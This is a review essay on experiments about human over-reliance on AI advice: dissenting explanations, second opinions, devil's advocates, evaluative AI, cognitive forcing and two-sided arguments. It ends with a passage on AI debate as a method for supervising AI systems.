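In the study, 178 people recruited online judged whether 20 hotel reviews were real or fake. The real ones came from a travel website, and crowd workers who had seen only the hotel's name and website wrote the fakes. Everyone saw the same AI predictions, 8 of which were wrong, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes. About 45 people used each of four displays. The first showed only the prediction, and the second also highlighted the words that supported it. The third added a dissenting explanation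 to the second, which consisted of a statement that another model predicted the opposite and highlights on the words supporting that answer. The fourth highlighted words supporting each answer, but all the highlights came from the model that made the prediction.

People who saw the dissenting explanation accepted fewer of the wrong predictions than people who saw only the case for the prediction (p < 0.001). They also accepted fewer than people who saw the first model's evidence on both sides (p = 0.009), so the presence of opposing evidence alone doesn't explain the result. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. People who saw the dissenting explanation reported the lowest trust.

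Reingold and colleagues had also expected people to accept more wrong predictions with a single explanation than with none, but this did not happen. The dissenting explanation therefore seems to have made people less inclined to follow the prediction itself, and was probably not just undoing the harm of a one-sided explanation.

The researchers later gave the same reviews to 45 people without any AI help, who judged 61% of them correctly. Their answers matched the AI's predictions only a little more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.115 (0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). Kappa was 0.34 among people who saw one explanation, but people who also saw the dissenting explanation were close to the unaided group. It seems the two models roughly cancelled out and people went back to their own judgement. One participant described looking at the AI's highlights briefly and then going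 with their own view.

### The correct predictions that people rejected

Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have fallen if the dissenting explanation had only led people to reject correct predictions. But there were only two possible answers, so if accuracy really stayed the same, people must have rejected as many additional correct predictions as additional incorrect ones.

The study also doesn't show that accuracy stayed the same. Judging from the unaided group's margin of error, a comparison between two groups of this size could easily miss a drop of four or five percentage points.

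The choice of reviews made a large drop unlikely in any case. The first model was right on 60% of them, almost exactly what people scored unaided, so ignoring it would barely lower their accuracy. The researchers took the 20 reviews from 32 on which the models disagreed, to balance the first model's right and wrong predictions more evenly. The second model therefore disagreed with the first on every review and was wrong on 12 of the 20.

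A user who saw every disagreement would probably do worse. The first model was more accurate overall than the second, so it should be right in most of their disagreements. A user who became equally doubtful each time would reject more correct predictions than incorrect ones.

### Disagreement without an argument

Nobody in the hotel study saw the second model's prediction without its highlighted words. People may have reacted to the fact that the two predictions differed and paid little attention to the highlighted words.

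Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested second opinions that came without an argument. In their first experiment, 428 online workers judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15. Most also saw a judgement of each review made earlier by another worker, who hadn't seen the AI's predictions. Depending on the participant's group, these judgements agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% or 30% of the reviews.

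In all three groups, people accepted fewer wrong predictions than those who saw no second opinion, but also rejected more right ones. Accuracy did not differ significantly. Even in the group whose second opinions agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.1. Over 20 reviews, each person in that group accepted on average 0.6 fewer wrong predictions and rejected 0.9 more right ones.

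If the AI had been wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews, as it was in the hotel study, the same percentage changes would have meant that people accepted about 1.0 fewer wrong predictions and rejected about 0.7 more right ones. So a second opinion with no argument could produce roughly what Reingold and colleagues found, which was lower over-reliance and little change in accuracy.

People reacted about as strongly when the second opinion was mistaken as when it was correct. In Lu and colleagues' statistical model, a second opinion that disagreed with the AI cut the odds of following the AI by 61–70% when the AI was right and by 62–75% when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that people used the amount of disagreement to judge how good the AI was in general, without working out who was right about each review.

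Many participants can't have read the reviews properly. Each review had at least 280 words, for a total of at least 5,600, yet the median participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. Doctors who examine each patient might be better at telling a good second opinion from a bad one.

The researchers told the 516 people in a second experiment that the second opinions came either from another worker or from another AI trained with a different algorithm. All of them actually came from the same workers as before. The stated source did not significantly affect how much people relied on the first AI. Two of the four groups who saw second opinions were significantly less accurate than people who saw none.

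This experiment shows that the label matters little, but it cannot show whether a real second model would give more useful advice than a person. A model and a person may make different mistakes, and a second opinion is most useful when it correctly judges the cases that the first gets wrong.

### Letting people ask for a second opinion

Second opinions would do less harm if people saw them mainly when the AI was wrong. In their third experiment, Lu and colleagues gave some of their 336 participants a button to request a second opinion. Only about a third of those with the button ever used it.

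Participants who did use the button were slightly more likely to do so when the AI was wrong. In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, for example, they requested one on 50.6% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 46.5% of those it got right. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086 across the two groups with a button).

The researchers then compared the 31 people in that group who had used the button with similar people who did not have it. Those who had asked for second opinions accepted 47% of wrong predictions, compared with 61% for the others, and did not reject significantly more correct ones. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but the difference was not significant. When the second opinions usually disagreed with the AI, people who asked for them did reject significantly more correct predictions.

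The first result is encouraging, but people chose whether to press the button. The researchers matched them on characteristics such as age, education and score on a short reasoning test, but these cannot account for everything that makes someone seek a second opinion. People who already doubted the AI may have been more likely both to press the button and to reject the AI's mistakes. The majority, who never asked for an opposing view, could not benefit from one. Weld and Bansal's proposal to let users ask about other outcomes has the same weakness.

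### An argument without real disagreement

A devil's advocate argues against a position whether or not they disagree with it. Earlier research on groups found that people take dissent more seriously when the dissenter believes it, and that people who play devil's advocate may worry about how the group will treat them. Giving the role to a language model avoids that worry, but users have no reason to think the model believes what it writes.

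*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 350 people in 120 groups of two or three. The groups predicted whether each of eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each one, members first answered alone, then saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case in an online chat, and answered again. The majority's final answer became the group's decision.

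The researchers deliberately trained the AI on data that left out Black defendants with few previous crimes. In the set used for the experiment, the AI was right for 37.5% of these defendants and 62.5% of the others. Each group judged two of these defendants and six others, so the AI was right about 56% of the time on average.

Some groups discussed the case on their own, while others also had a devil's advocate run by GPT-3.5. It argued either against the AI's prediction or against the majority's first answer. In one version, it posted three short criticisms at the start of the discussion and nothing more. In the other, it replied whenever someone's message analysed the case and agreed with the position it was meant to oppose, questioning the writer's reasoning in a sentence or two.

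Only the version that argued against the AI and replied during the discussion significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.047). This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared four versions with the control group on several measures, and one result just below 0.05 could easily arise by chance. They also found no significant change in how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong. Most of the improvement came from the kinds of defendants the AI had seen in training, so the devil's advocate did little about the bias the researchers had built in.

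The version that posted criticisms of the AI only at the start may have made groups more likely to follow its correct predictions (p = 0.062). If this effect is real, some groups may have found the criticisms weak and become more confident in the AI. In Hirt and Markman's study, baseball fans similarly kept their high estimates for the Expos after explaining how a much weaker team might win.

In Lu and colleagues' first two experiments, people who saw disagreement without arguments relied less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Chiang and colleagues gave groups arguments from a devil's advocate, but it opposed every prediction, so its opposition did not indicate that a particular prediction was wrong. The groups' over-reliance did not fall detectably. These results fit the idea that people respond more to disagreement than to arguments, though the two studies used different tasks,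 and members of Chiang and colleagues' groups could also argue among themselves.

People may also dislike the devil's advocate that helps them most. Groups with the most successful version gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes another possible benefit in groups whose members had unequal power. A junior member felt less isolated with an AI devil's advocate in the discussion because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted it was worth the effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway.

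### One dissenter among several models

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested advice from one, three or five models, each with its own explanation. In the main study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. They answered first without help, then again after seeing the advice. Each model was a decision tree that was right on 35 of the 50 cases. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each tree's prediction from the three features that most influenced it.

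People with three models were more accurate than people with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, they averaged 73.7%, compared with 70.6%. People with five models were not significantly more accurate than people with one on any task. The improvement with three may have come partly from people following the majority without weighing the arguments. If three models are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. The real models learned from the same data, so their majority was probably less accurate than that.

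The table shows how often people changed their minds when their first answer differed from the majority of the three models.

| Task | Models | Switched to the majority when it was right | Kept their own answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All three agreed | 90% | 21% |
| Income | One dissented | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | All three agreed | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | One dissented | 31% | 75% |
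| Dating | All three agreed | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | One dissented | 37% | 65% |

When one model dissented, people were much better at resisting a wrong majority, but they also rejected a right majority more often. In these cases, the dissenting model gave the same answer as the person, since there were only two possible answers. This agreement may have encouraged people to keep an answer they already preferred rather than consider one they had overlooked.

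The researchers did not randomize which cases the models disagreed on, and models may disagree more often on difficult cases, where people would hesitate anyway. Every dissenting model also came with an explanation, so we cannot tell from the figures whether people reacted to the explanation or only to the disagreement.

People became more accurate after seeing advice from five models that split four to one. When the models split three to two, accuracy did not improve significantly, and on two of the three tasks people became less confident.

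In another study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three models human names, photographs and a conversational style. This did not significantly change accuracy or reliance. Lu and colleagues similarly found that it made no difference whether people thought a second opinion came from a person or an AI.

### Two assessments from one model

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, compared disagreements shown with and without arguments, which the hotel study did not do, but both sides came from the same model. The researchers asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 assessed each car three times, once from photographs, once from specifications such as mileage, and once from both. Everyone saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the other two. Within each half, some people saw a short explanation with every assessment and others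 saw none.

When the photographs and specifications led to different answers, one of them had to contradict the combined assessment, so any explanation of that answer was a counter-argument. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined assessment was right 75% of the time, both when the two answers agreed and when they differed.

| | Combined assessment only | All three assessments |
|---|---|---|
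| Photographs and specifications agreed: followed a right assessment | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Photographs and specifications agreed: rejected a wrong assessment | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Photographs and specifications disagreed: followed a right assessment | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Photographs and specifications disagreed: rejected a wrong assessment | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the disagreement made almost no difference, and adding explanations did not significantly change this. When people saw the agreement, they followed the AI more, including when it was wrong, although all the assessments came from one model and may have shared the same errors.

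Explanations improved accuracy across all the cars by 2.9 percentage points, mostly because people followed the AI more often when it was right. There was no significant change in how often they caught its mistakes. The AI was right on 75% of the cars and none of the four groups scored above 67%, so following it more often was likely to help.

Everyone in the hotel study who saw the models disagree also saw each model's reasons. The study therefore does not show that adding reasons to a simple disagreement can increase over-reliance, though Mishra and colleagues cite it as evidence of this.

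It is unclear why people ignored the disagreement here but reacted strongly to Lu and colleagues' second opinions. They may have assumed that the combined assessment already accounted for both sides, whereas they had to weigh an outside opinion themselves. This would also explain why Reingold and colleagues' participants responded more to a second model than to opposing evidence from the first. But the car explanations were also very short, and none addressed why the photographs and specifications had led to different answers.

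Mishra and colleagues suggest explaining that conflict directly, and hiding the separate assessments when they agree so that users don't mistake agreement for proof. They have not yet tested either idea.

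## What happens when users see evidence for every outcome and no prediction?

In most of the experiments so far, people saw counter-arguments next to a recommendation and often followed the recommendation anyway. Some researchers think the recommendation itself is the problem and that a program should show only the evidence.

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for this approach using two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and then explains why. Most AI advice works this way. Prudence asks what you have in mind, then gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

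In Miller's view, a recommendation makes people *fixate*, or look for evidence for one hypothesis without considering others. A contrastive explanation doesn't help, because it supports only the recommended option. A doctor who disagrees with the program learns nothing about the strengths of their own diagnosis, and must now judge the program's reasoning as well as the patient's illness.

Miller proposes *hypothesis-driven support*, also called evaluative AI, in which a program supplies evidence for and against whichever outcomes the user wants to consider. In one example, a doctor examines a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The program highlights the three most likely without recommending any. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the program lists the lesion's colour, position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the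 lesion's asymmetry, itching and recent change in colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then examine the other diagnoses in the same way.

According to research that Miller cites, experts already decide in a similar way. They use intuition to narrow the options and then test them one at a time. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people the case against what they currently believe, but a weaker reason to hide the program's answer, because a doctor could test a recommendation in the same way.

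Miller still sees a role for recommendations, which may work better when the stakes are low, time is short, or an organisation has to make many decisions. Hypothesis-driven support is meant for less frequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where a person is accountable for the result and has time to explore the options.

### Delaying the answer, or leaving it out

Other researchers had already tried making people think before they see the AI's answer, an approach they call *cognitive forcing*. It comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) gives the examples of checklists, pauses during diagnosis, and a rule that doctors must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

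Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing on 199 online workers. The workers saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of cases. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

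| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy, probably because people also relied less on the AI when it was right. In those cases, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately (both figures are estimated from the averages). Both groups did much worse than the AI alone.

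Cognitive forcing does not always reduce over-reliance either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-participant experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. Miller compares cognitive forcing to Bluster pausing before giving an opinion. People may think harder during the pause, but they still get evidence about only one answer.

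*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat. Some participants saw a hint, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", but no answer, so they had to work out which meal the hint favoured. They made better decisions than people without help, and they also did better on later questions about the same foods. On a scale where 1 means correcting every earlier mistake, their average learning score was 0.34, compared with 0.14 for people who only found out whether they had been right. A second group of participants showed the same pattern.

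In two other experiments, people saw the recommended answer along with the hint, either before or after making their own choice. They also made better decisions, but they learned no more than people without help. Gajos and Mamykina think people who have to reach the answer themselves process the hint more carefully. However, their simulated AI was always right, so the experiments can't show whether leaving out the answer reduces over-reliance. Each hint also supported only one of the two meals.

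### Evidence about three possible house prices

Le, Miller and colleagues tested Miller's proposal. They asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price, based on six features such as age, location and quality of construction. Everyone saw the features and some weights of evidence, which measure how strongly each feature counts for or against a price.

One group saw the price the AI predicted and the evidence about that price. Another saw the same evidence but was not told the prediction or which price the evidence concerned. The hypothesis-driven group saw the evidence about all three prices but no prediction. The AI was right about six of the houses and wrong about the other six, but participants did not know this.

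Participants divided 100 points between the three prices to show how likely they thought each one was. The researchers then calculated a *Brier score*, which penalises people for being confident when wrong or unsure when right:

Brier score = average of (probability given to the chosen price − result)²

The result is 1 if the chosen price is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who gives their choice 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if they are right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if they are wrong. Lower scores are better.

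| | Prediction and its evidence | The same evidence, no prediction | Evidence about all three prices, no prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The hypothesis-driven group had a significantly better Brier score than either of the other groups. Compared with people who saw the prediction, its members agreed on average with about 1.2 fewer of the AI's six wrong answers, but disagreed with about 0.4 more of its six right ones. The groups took about the same time.

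The Brier score improved only modestly, however. Someone who reported 50% confidence in their chosen price every time would score 0.25, whether they were right or wrong. All three groups averaged worse than that, so even the hypothesis-driven group was too confident for such a difficult set of houses.

Two of the groups never saw a prediction, so Le and colleagues measured their "reliance" by counting how often people's answers matched the AI's hidden prediction. Some of these answers would have matched without any AI, but we can't tell how many because the experiment had no unaided group.

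### Which change made the difference?

Unlike an ordinary recommendation, the hypothesis-driven display hides the prediction and adds evidence about the other outcomes. One group saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction, which helps separate the effects of these two changes. Hiding the prediction reduced over-reliance by about 20 percentage points, and adding the rest of the evidence reduced it by only one more. So the evidence about other outcomes probably did little to stop people from agreeing with the AI's mistakes.

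The extra evidence did help people agree with the AI when it was right. When the researchers hid the prediction, under-reliance rose from 17.8% to 41.3% among people who saw evidence about a single price, but only to 24.4% among people who saw evidence about every price. The second group also had a better Brier score than the first. Some of this benefit may have come from labels rather than the extra evidence, because the single price was unnamed and people had to guess which one the evidence was about.

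The experiment had no fourth group that saw both the prediction and the evidence about all three prices, so it cannot rule out that people would have done equally well if they had also seen the prediction.

Le and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out how people used each display. They gave 95 new participants the same task and asked them to explain each answer in writing. They removed poor-quality responses and sorted the remaining 1,031 explanations by whether people had used the AI's evidence or had judged the house from its features and their own knowledge.

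For most of the houses, people who saw evidence about every price used it more than the other groups did. Those who saw the prediction tended to use the features to check it. One rejected a prediction because they thought the model hadn't accounted for the house being very old. People who saw evidence about an unnamed price often ignored the evidence and judged the house themselves.

People could also see from the full evidence when the AI was unsure. For one house, a participant noted that a low and a medium price had about the same amount of evidence on each side. The participant considered both possible and chose medium because its evidence was "more balanced". Someone who saw only the evidence for the predicted price would not have known that another price was almost as well supported.

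But people can rely too much on evidence as well as on predictions. For another house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant in the hypothesis-driven group chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Users could also usually work out the hidden prediction by adding up the weights for each price. The display may have helped because they had to compare the prices before they reached that answer.

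### How much evidence people require

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, included a version of the missing fourth group, though for a different task. They gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The sets included words that could suggest a theme that wasn't there. Each person completed ten puzzles with feedback and ten without. GPT-4 generated the AI's advice in advance, and the researchers adjusted it to be right 70% of the time.

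The researchers suspected that two displays could lead to equal accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. To find out, they used *signal detection theory*, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The calculation starts with the *hit rate* H, the share of real themes that a person accepts, and the *false alarm rate* F, the share of false themes that they accept. Then:

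sensitivity d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. *Sensitivity* is higher when people are better at telling real themes from false ones. The *decision criterion* is higher when they require more evidence before saying a theme is present.

For example, someone who accepts 80% of real themes and 20% of false ones has a sensitivity of 1.68 and a criterion of 0. Someone who accepts 63% of real themes and 9% of false ones has almost the same sensitivity, 1.67, but a criterion of 0.50. The second person is about as good at telling real themes from false ones but is more cautious. If their criterion fell by 0.2, they would accept about 71% of real themes and 13% of false ones.

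Neither accuracy, which the researchers measured with Brier scores, nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. The criterion did.

| What people saw | Criterion compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| A recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation, with alternatives they could explore | −0.21 |
| Evidence they could explore, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

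All three groups that saw a recommendation accepted themes on less evidence than people without AI help. People who could explore alternatives lowered their criterion for accepting a theme about as much as people who saw only a recommendation. This suggests that adding counter-arguments to a recommendation may not undo its influence, even when people can choose which alternatives to examine.

Exploring alternatives may still have had some effect over time. People who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, lowered their criterion further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, but people who could also explore alternatives did not.

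The result for people who saw evidence but no recommendation is less clear. Their criterion did not differ significantly from that of people without AI help, but this does not show that the two were the same. Judging from the margin of error, the true difference could have been from about −0.21 to +0.03, a range that includes the shift among people who saw only a recommendation. Comparing these two AI-assisted groups directly would better test whether hiding the recommendation helped.

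Whether the lower criterion was harmful is also debatable. Benk and Miller compare the task to identifying a criminal suspect, where accepting weaker evidence could lead to more false accusations even if overall accuracy stayed the same. But people in this experiment were very cautious at baseline, with a criterion of 1.16. If real and false themes are equally common, and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best criterion is 0, and the recommendations moved people towards it. In cancer screening, where a missed tumour is usually worse than a false alarm, a designer might even want a lower criterion.

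A lower criterion means that people said "present" more readily, which doesn't establish that they over-relied on the AI by following it when it was wrong. If GPT-4 usually said that a theme was present, following it would lower people's criterion whether GPT-4 was right or wrong.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as vulnerable to this shift as novices, because participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but not a different criterion. However, the participants were members of the public doing word puzzles, so the finding may not apply to forensic analysts or doctors, who are trained to require a certain standard of evidence.

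### When there is little time to decide

In the experiments on house prices and word puzzles, people could consider the evidence at their own pace. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied emergencies, where doctors have to decide quickly. In an online experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and other medical staff trained to treat serious injuries listened to descriptions of 12 injured patients, based on real cases at a children's hospital. They decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each description lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had to answer within 30 seconds of its end.

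For some patients, participants had no AI support. For others, a display collected the patient's details as the description went on and highlighted abnormal or worsening signs. For the rest, the same display also showed risk estimates and recommendations at the end. The AI was simulated, and 75% of its recommendations were right.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
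|---|---|---|
| Information, compared with no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information and recommendations, compared with information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 means the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high. Only the combination of information and recommendations was significantly better than no AI. It was not significantly better than information alone, so the experiment does not show that the recommendations were necessary. Neither kind of support made people slower.

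Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that the information alone did not challenge people's first judgements. About half of participants' first answers came before they had heard any findings from the examination. After that, they may have looked for signs that they were right. A recommendation that disagreed with them could make them reconsider. One emergency doctor said this was useful even when the AI was wrong, because "it forces me to stop and think".

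The timing of the answers raises some doubt about this explanation. Final answers that participants settled on before the description ended were right 64% of the time when a recommendation was due to appear and 55% of the time when they got only information. The displays were identical up to that point, so the recommendations can't have influenced those answers when people first chose them. Some people changed wrong answers after seeing a recommendation, which would remove those answers from the count and raise the 64% figure, but this may not explain the whole gap.

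The information display was also only a partial version of what Miller proposes. It highlighted abnormal signs but did not present the case for or against each treatment. During design, the researchers showed doctors a layout that separated the evidence for an intervention from the evidence against it, but several preferred one that emphasised abnormalities and changes over time. Showing users evidence against their first answer might have challenged them as much as a recommendation did. Miller had already accepted that recommendations can be useful when time is limited.

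### Effort and engagement

Miller raises the objection that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, but replies that they may engage more when they control which options they examine and when the program fits the way they already think. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the idea independently and found little support for this reply. People who could see evidence for and against each hypothesis made limited use of it and did not make significantly better decisions.

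In the house-price study, people who saw evidence about every price often mentioned it in their written explanations, which seems to show the opposite. But Le and colleagues ran that experiment separately because they expected writing explanations to make people think harder than usual, so people may pay less attention to the evidence when they don't have to give reasons.

Weighing evidence can also take longer. In Benk and Miller's study, people without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds to decide on average, two-thirds longer than the 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. They were not significantly more accurate. The house-price experiment showed no such delay, perhaps because people saw all the evidence at once and didn't have to explore it, or because everyone had some kind of evidence to read.

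People do not always like systems that make them work harder. Buçinca and colleagues found that workers rated cognitive forcing as more complex than seeing the suggestion immediately. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the displays they trusted and liked least. The audience at Miller's talk preferred Prudence, but they were choosing between hypothetical friends and did not have to do the extra work. Miller expects users to choose the easier option and get worse results, and thinks designers may have to accept a less popular system to improve decisions.

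Replacing recommendations with evidence may also help some hospital staff much more than others. In Gajos and Mamykina's study, people who enjoy difficult thinking learned more from hints without answers than people who do not.

### When the AI is much better than the user

Hiding a recommendation can lead people to make more mistakes overall when the recommendation is usually right. The AI in the house-price experiment was wrong half the time, so people could easily benefit from agreeing with it less. If it had been right about 90 of 100 houses, and people's rates of over-reliance and under-reliance had stayed the same, those who saw only the evidence would have agreed with about two fewer wrong answers than those who saw the prediction, but rejected about six more right ones.

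People might behave differently with a better AI, since its evidence would point to the right answer more often. But experts may rely on an AI too little. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI's advice made less use of it, even though the AI was more accurate.

Miller's proposal allows for compromises between predicting one outcome and predicting none. A program could rule out unlikely options without choosing among the rest, as in the skin-lesion example. It could also let the user decide first, then show its own most likely answers only if they conflicted strongly with that decision. Users would then see the AI's advice only when it might change their decision, but they would still have to work out whether they or the AI had made the mistake.

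The trauma experiment gives some evidence that late advice can work this way. Participants saw a correct recommendation before finishing 203 decisions, and in 15 of these they changed a wrong answer to the right one. They saw an incorrect recommendation before finishing 71 decisions, and switched to a wrong answer in only two. Most had already chosen an answer by then, which may have protected them from bad advice. It may also have made them ignore good advice, since in 51 cases they kept a wrong answer after the correct recommendation appeared.

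## Do full written arguments for both answers help people find the right one?

Unlike highlighted words or weights of evidence, a written argument can explain why a fact favours an answer. Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from human-written arguments for two answers to law school admission questions, but their participants could see which answer the AI recommended. Si and colleagues gave no recommendation, so people read ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim and decided for themselves.

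The study had 80 online workers, 16 in each of five groups, who each judged 20 claims. People had written all the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half were false. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw, respectively, passages from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, both, or the two opposing arguments. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

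| What people saw with the claim | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Verdict, explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its verdict followed it 65% of the time, while those who read both arguments gave the same wrong answer 44% of the time. But when ChatGPT was right, reading both arguments raised the share of answers that disagreed with it from 13% to 27%. Both differences were significant. Because ChatGPT was usually right, the loss probably outweighed the gain. Overall accuracy works out at about 69% with both arguments, 74% with the verdict and explanation, and 73% with the passages.

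The two-argument display added the opposing case and hid the verdict, so either change could have reduced over-reliance. In the house-price experiment by Le and colleagues, most of the effect came from hiding the prediction. The same may be true here, since when ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw only the claim were right 49% of the time, not far below the 56% for people who saw two arguments.

In 41.8% of their written reasons, people said they had chosen the side with the stronger argument. One person rejected a supporting argument for "trying too hard to make the claim true". Choosing the stronger argument works only if the true side usually has it. The arguments also made people less confident than the Wikipedia passages did, whether their answers were right or wrong, so the lower confidence did not help to spot mistakes.

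### Arguments for and against an answer on the screen

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) kept the AI's answer visible. The study gave high school graduates eight problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, chosen to be too hard for most of them to solve. The language model DeepSeek R1 had answered four correctly and four incorrectly, and participants judged whether each answer was right. Each group had 25 people.

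| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Adding the case against the answer made people accept fewer wrong answers and fewer right ones, as in the fact-checking study. This time accuracy was slightly higher than with the one-sided argument, by about four judgements in 200, partly because the AI was wrong half the time, so rejecting its answers was less often a mistake. Even the 11-point drop in over-reliance could be due to chance, since each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers.

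In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw arguments for both answers accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and so did people who saw R1's full reasoning. The two-sided explanation made people more sceptical, but no better at choosing which answers to doubt. This contradicts the study's conclusion that the two-sided explanation was the only one that genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

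### Two advocates and a judge

In the studies so far, neither argument rebutted the other, as each would in a debate. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems would defend opposing answers in front of a human judge who knows less than they do. If developers trained each system to win, neither could safely make a false claim that its opponent could expose. Honesty should therefore be the best strategy if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues put it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023).

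Debate resembles hypothesis-driven support in that the judge does not see a recommendation, but it gives the judge arguments instead of weights. Early experiments used human writers in place of future AI systems. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long stories, mostly science fiction. Each argument came with up to three quotations from the story. The writers earned five times as much for persuading a judge of a wrong answer as they did for a right one.

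The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story, about 5,000 words long, and choose between two answers. With the story alone, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to 72–74%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to 68–72%. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges who replied said they had distrusted and ignored the arguments.

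Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments had failed because the writers could not respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), they hired new writers to rebut the original arguments, and gave 16 carefully selected judges five minutes for each decision. Accuracy was 74.8% when judges had the story and quotations, 72.8% when they also had the arguments, and 72.2% when they had the rebuttals too. Judges could decline to answer, and did so about equally often with and without arguments. None of these differences was significant.

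### When the judge cannot read the story

Michael and colleagues used questions from the same collection but did not let judges open the story. They recruited 19 people, most of them from a university debating team, to take turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that judges knew they were genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop.

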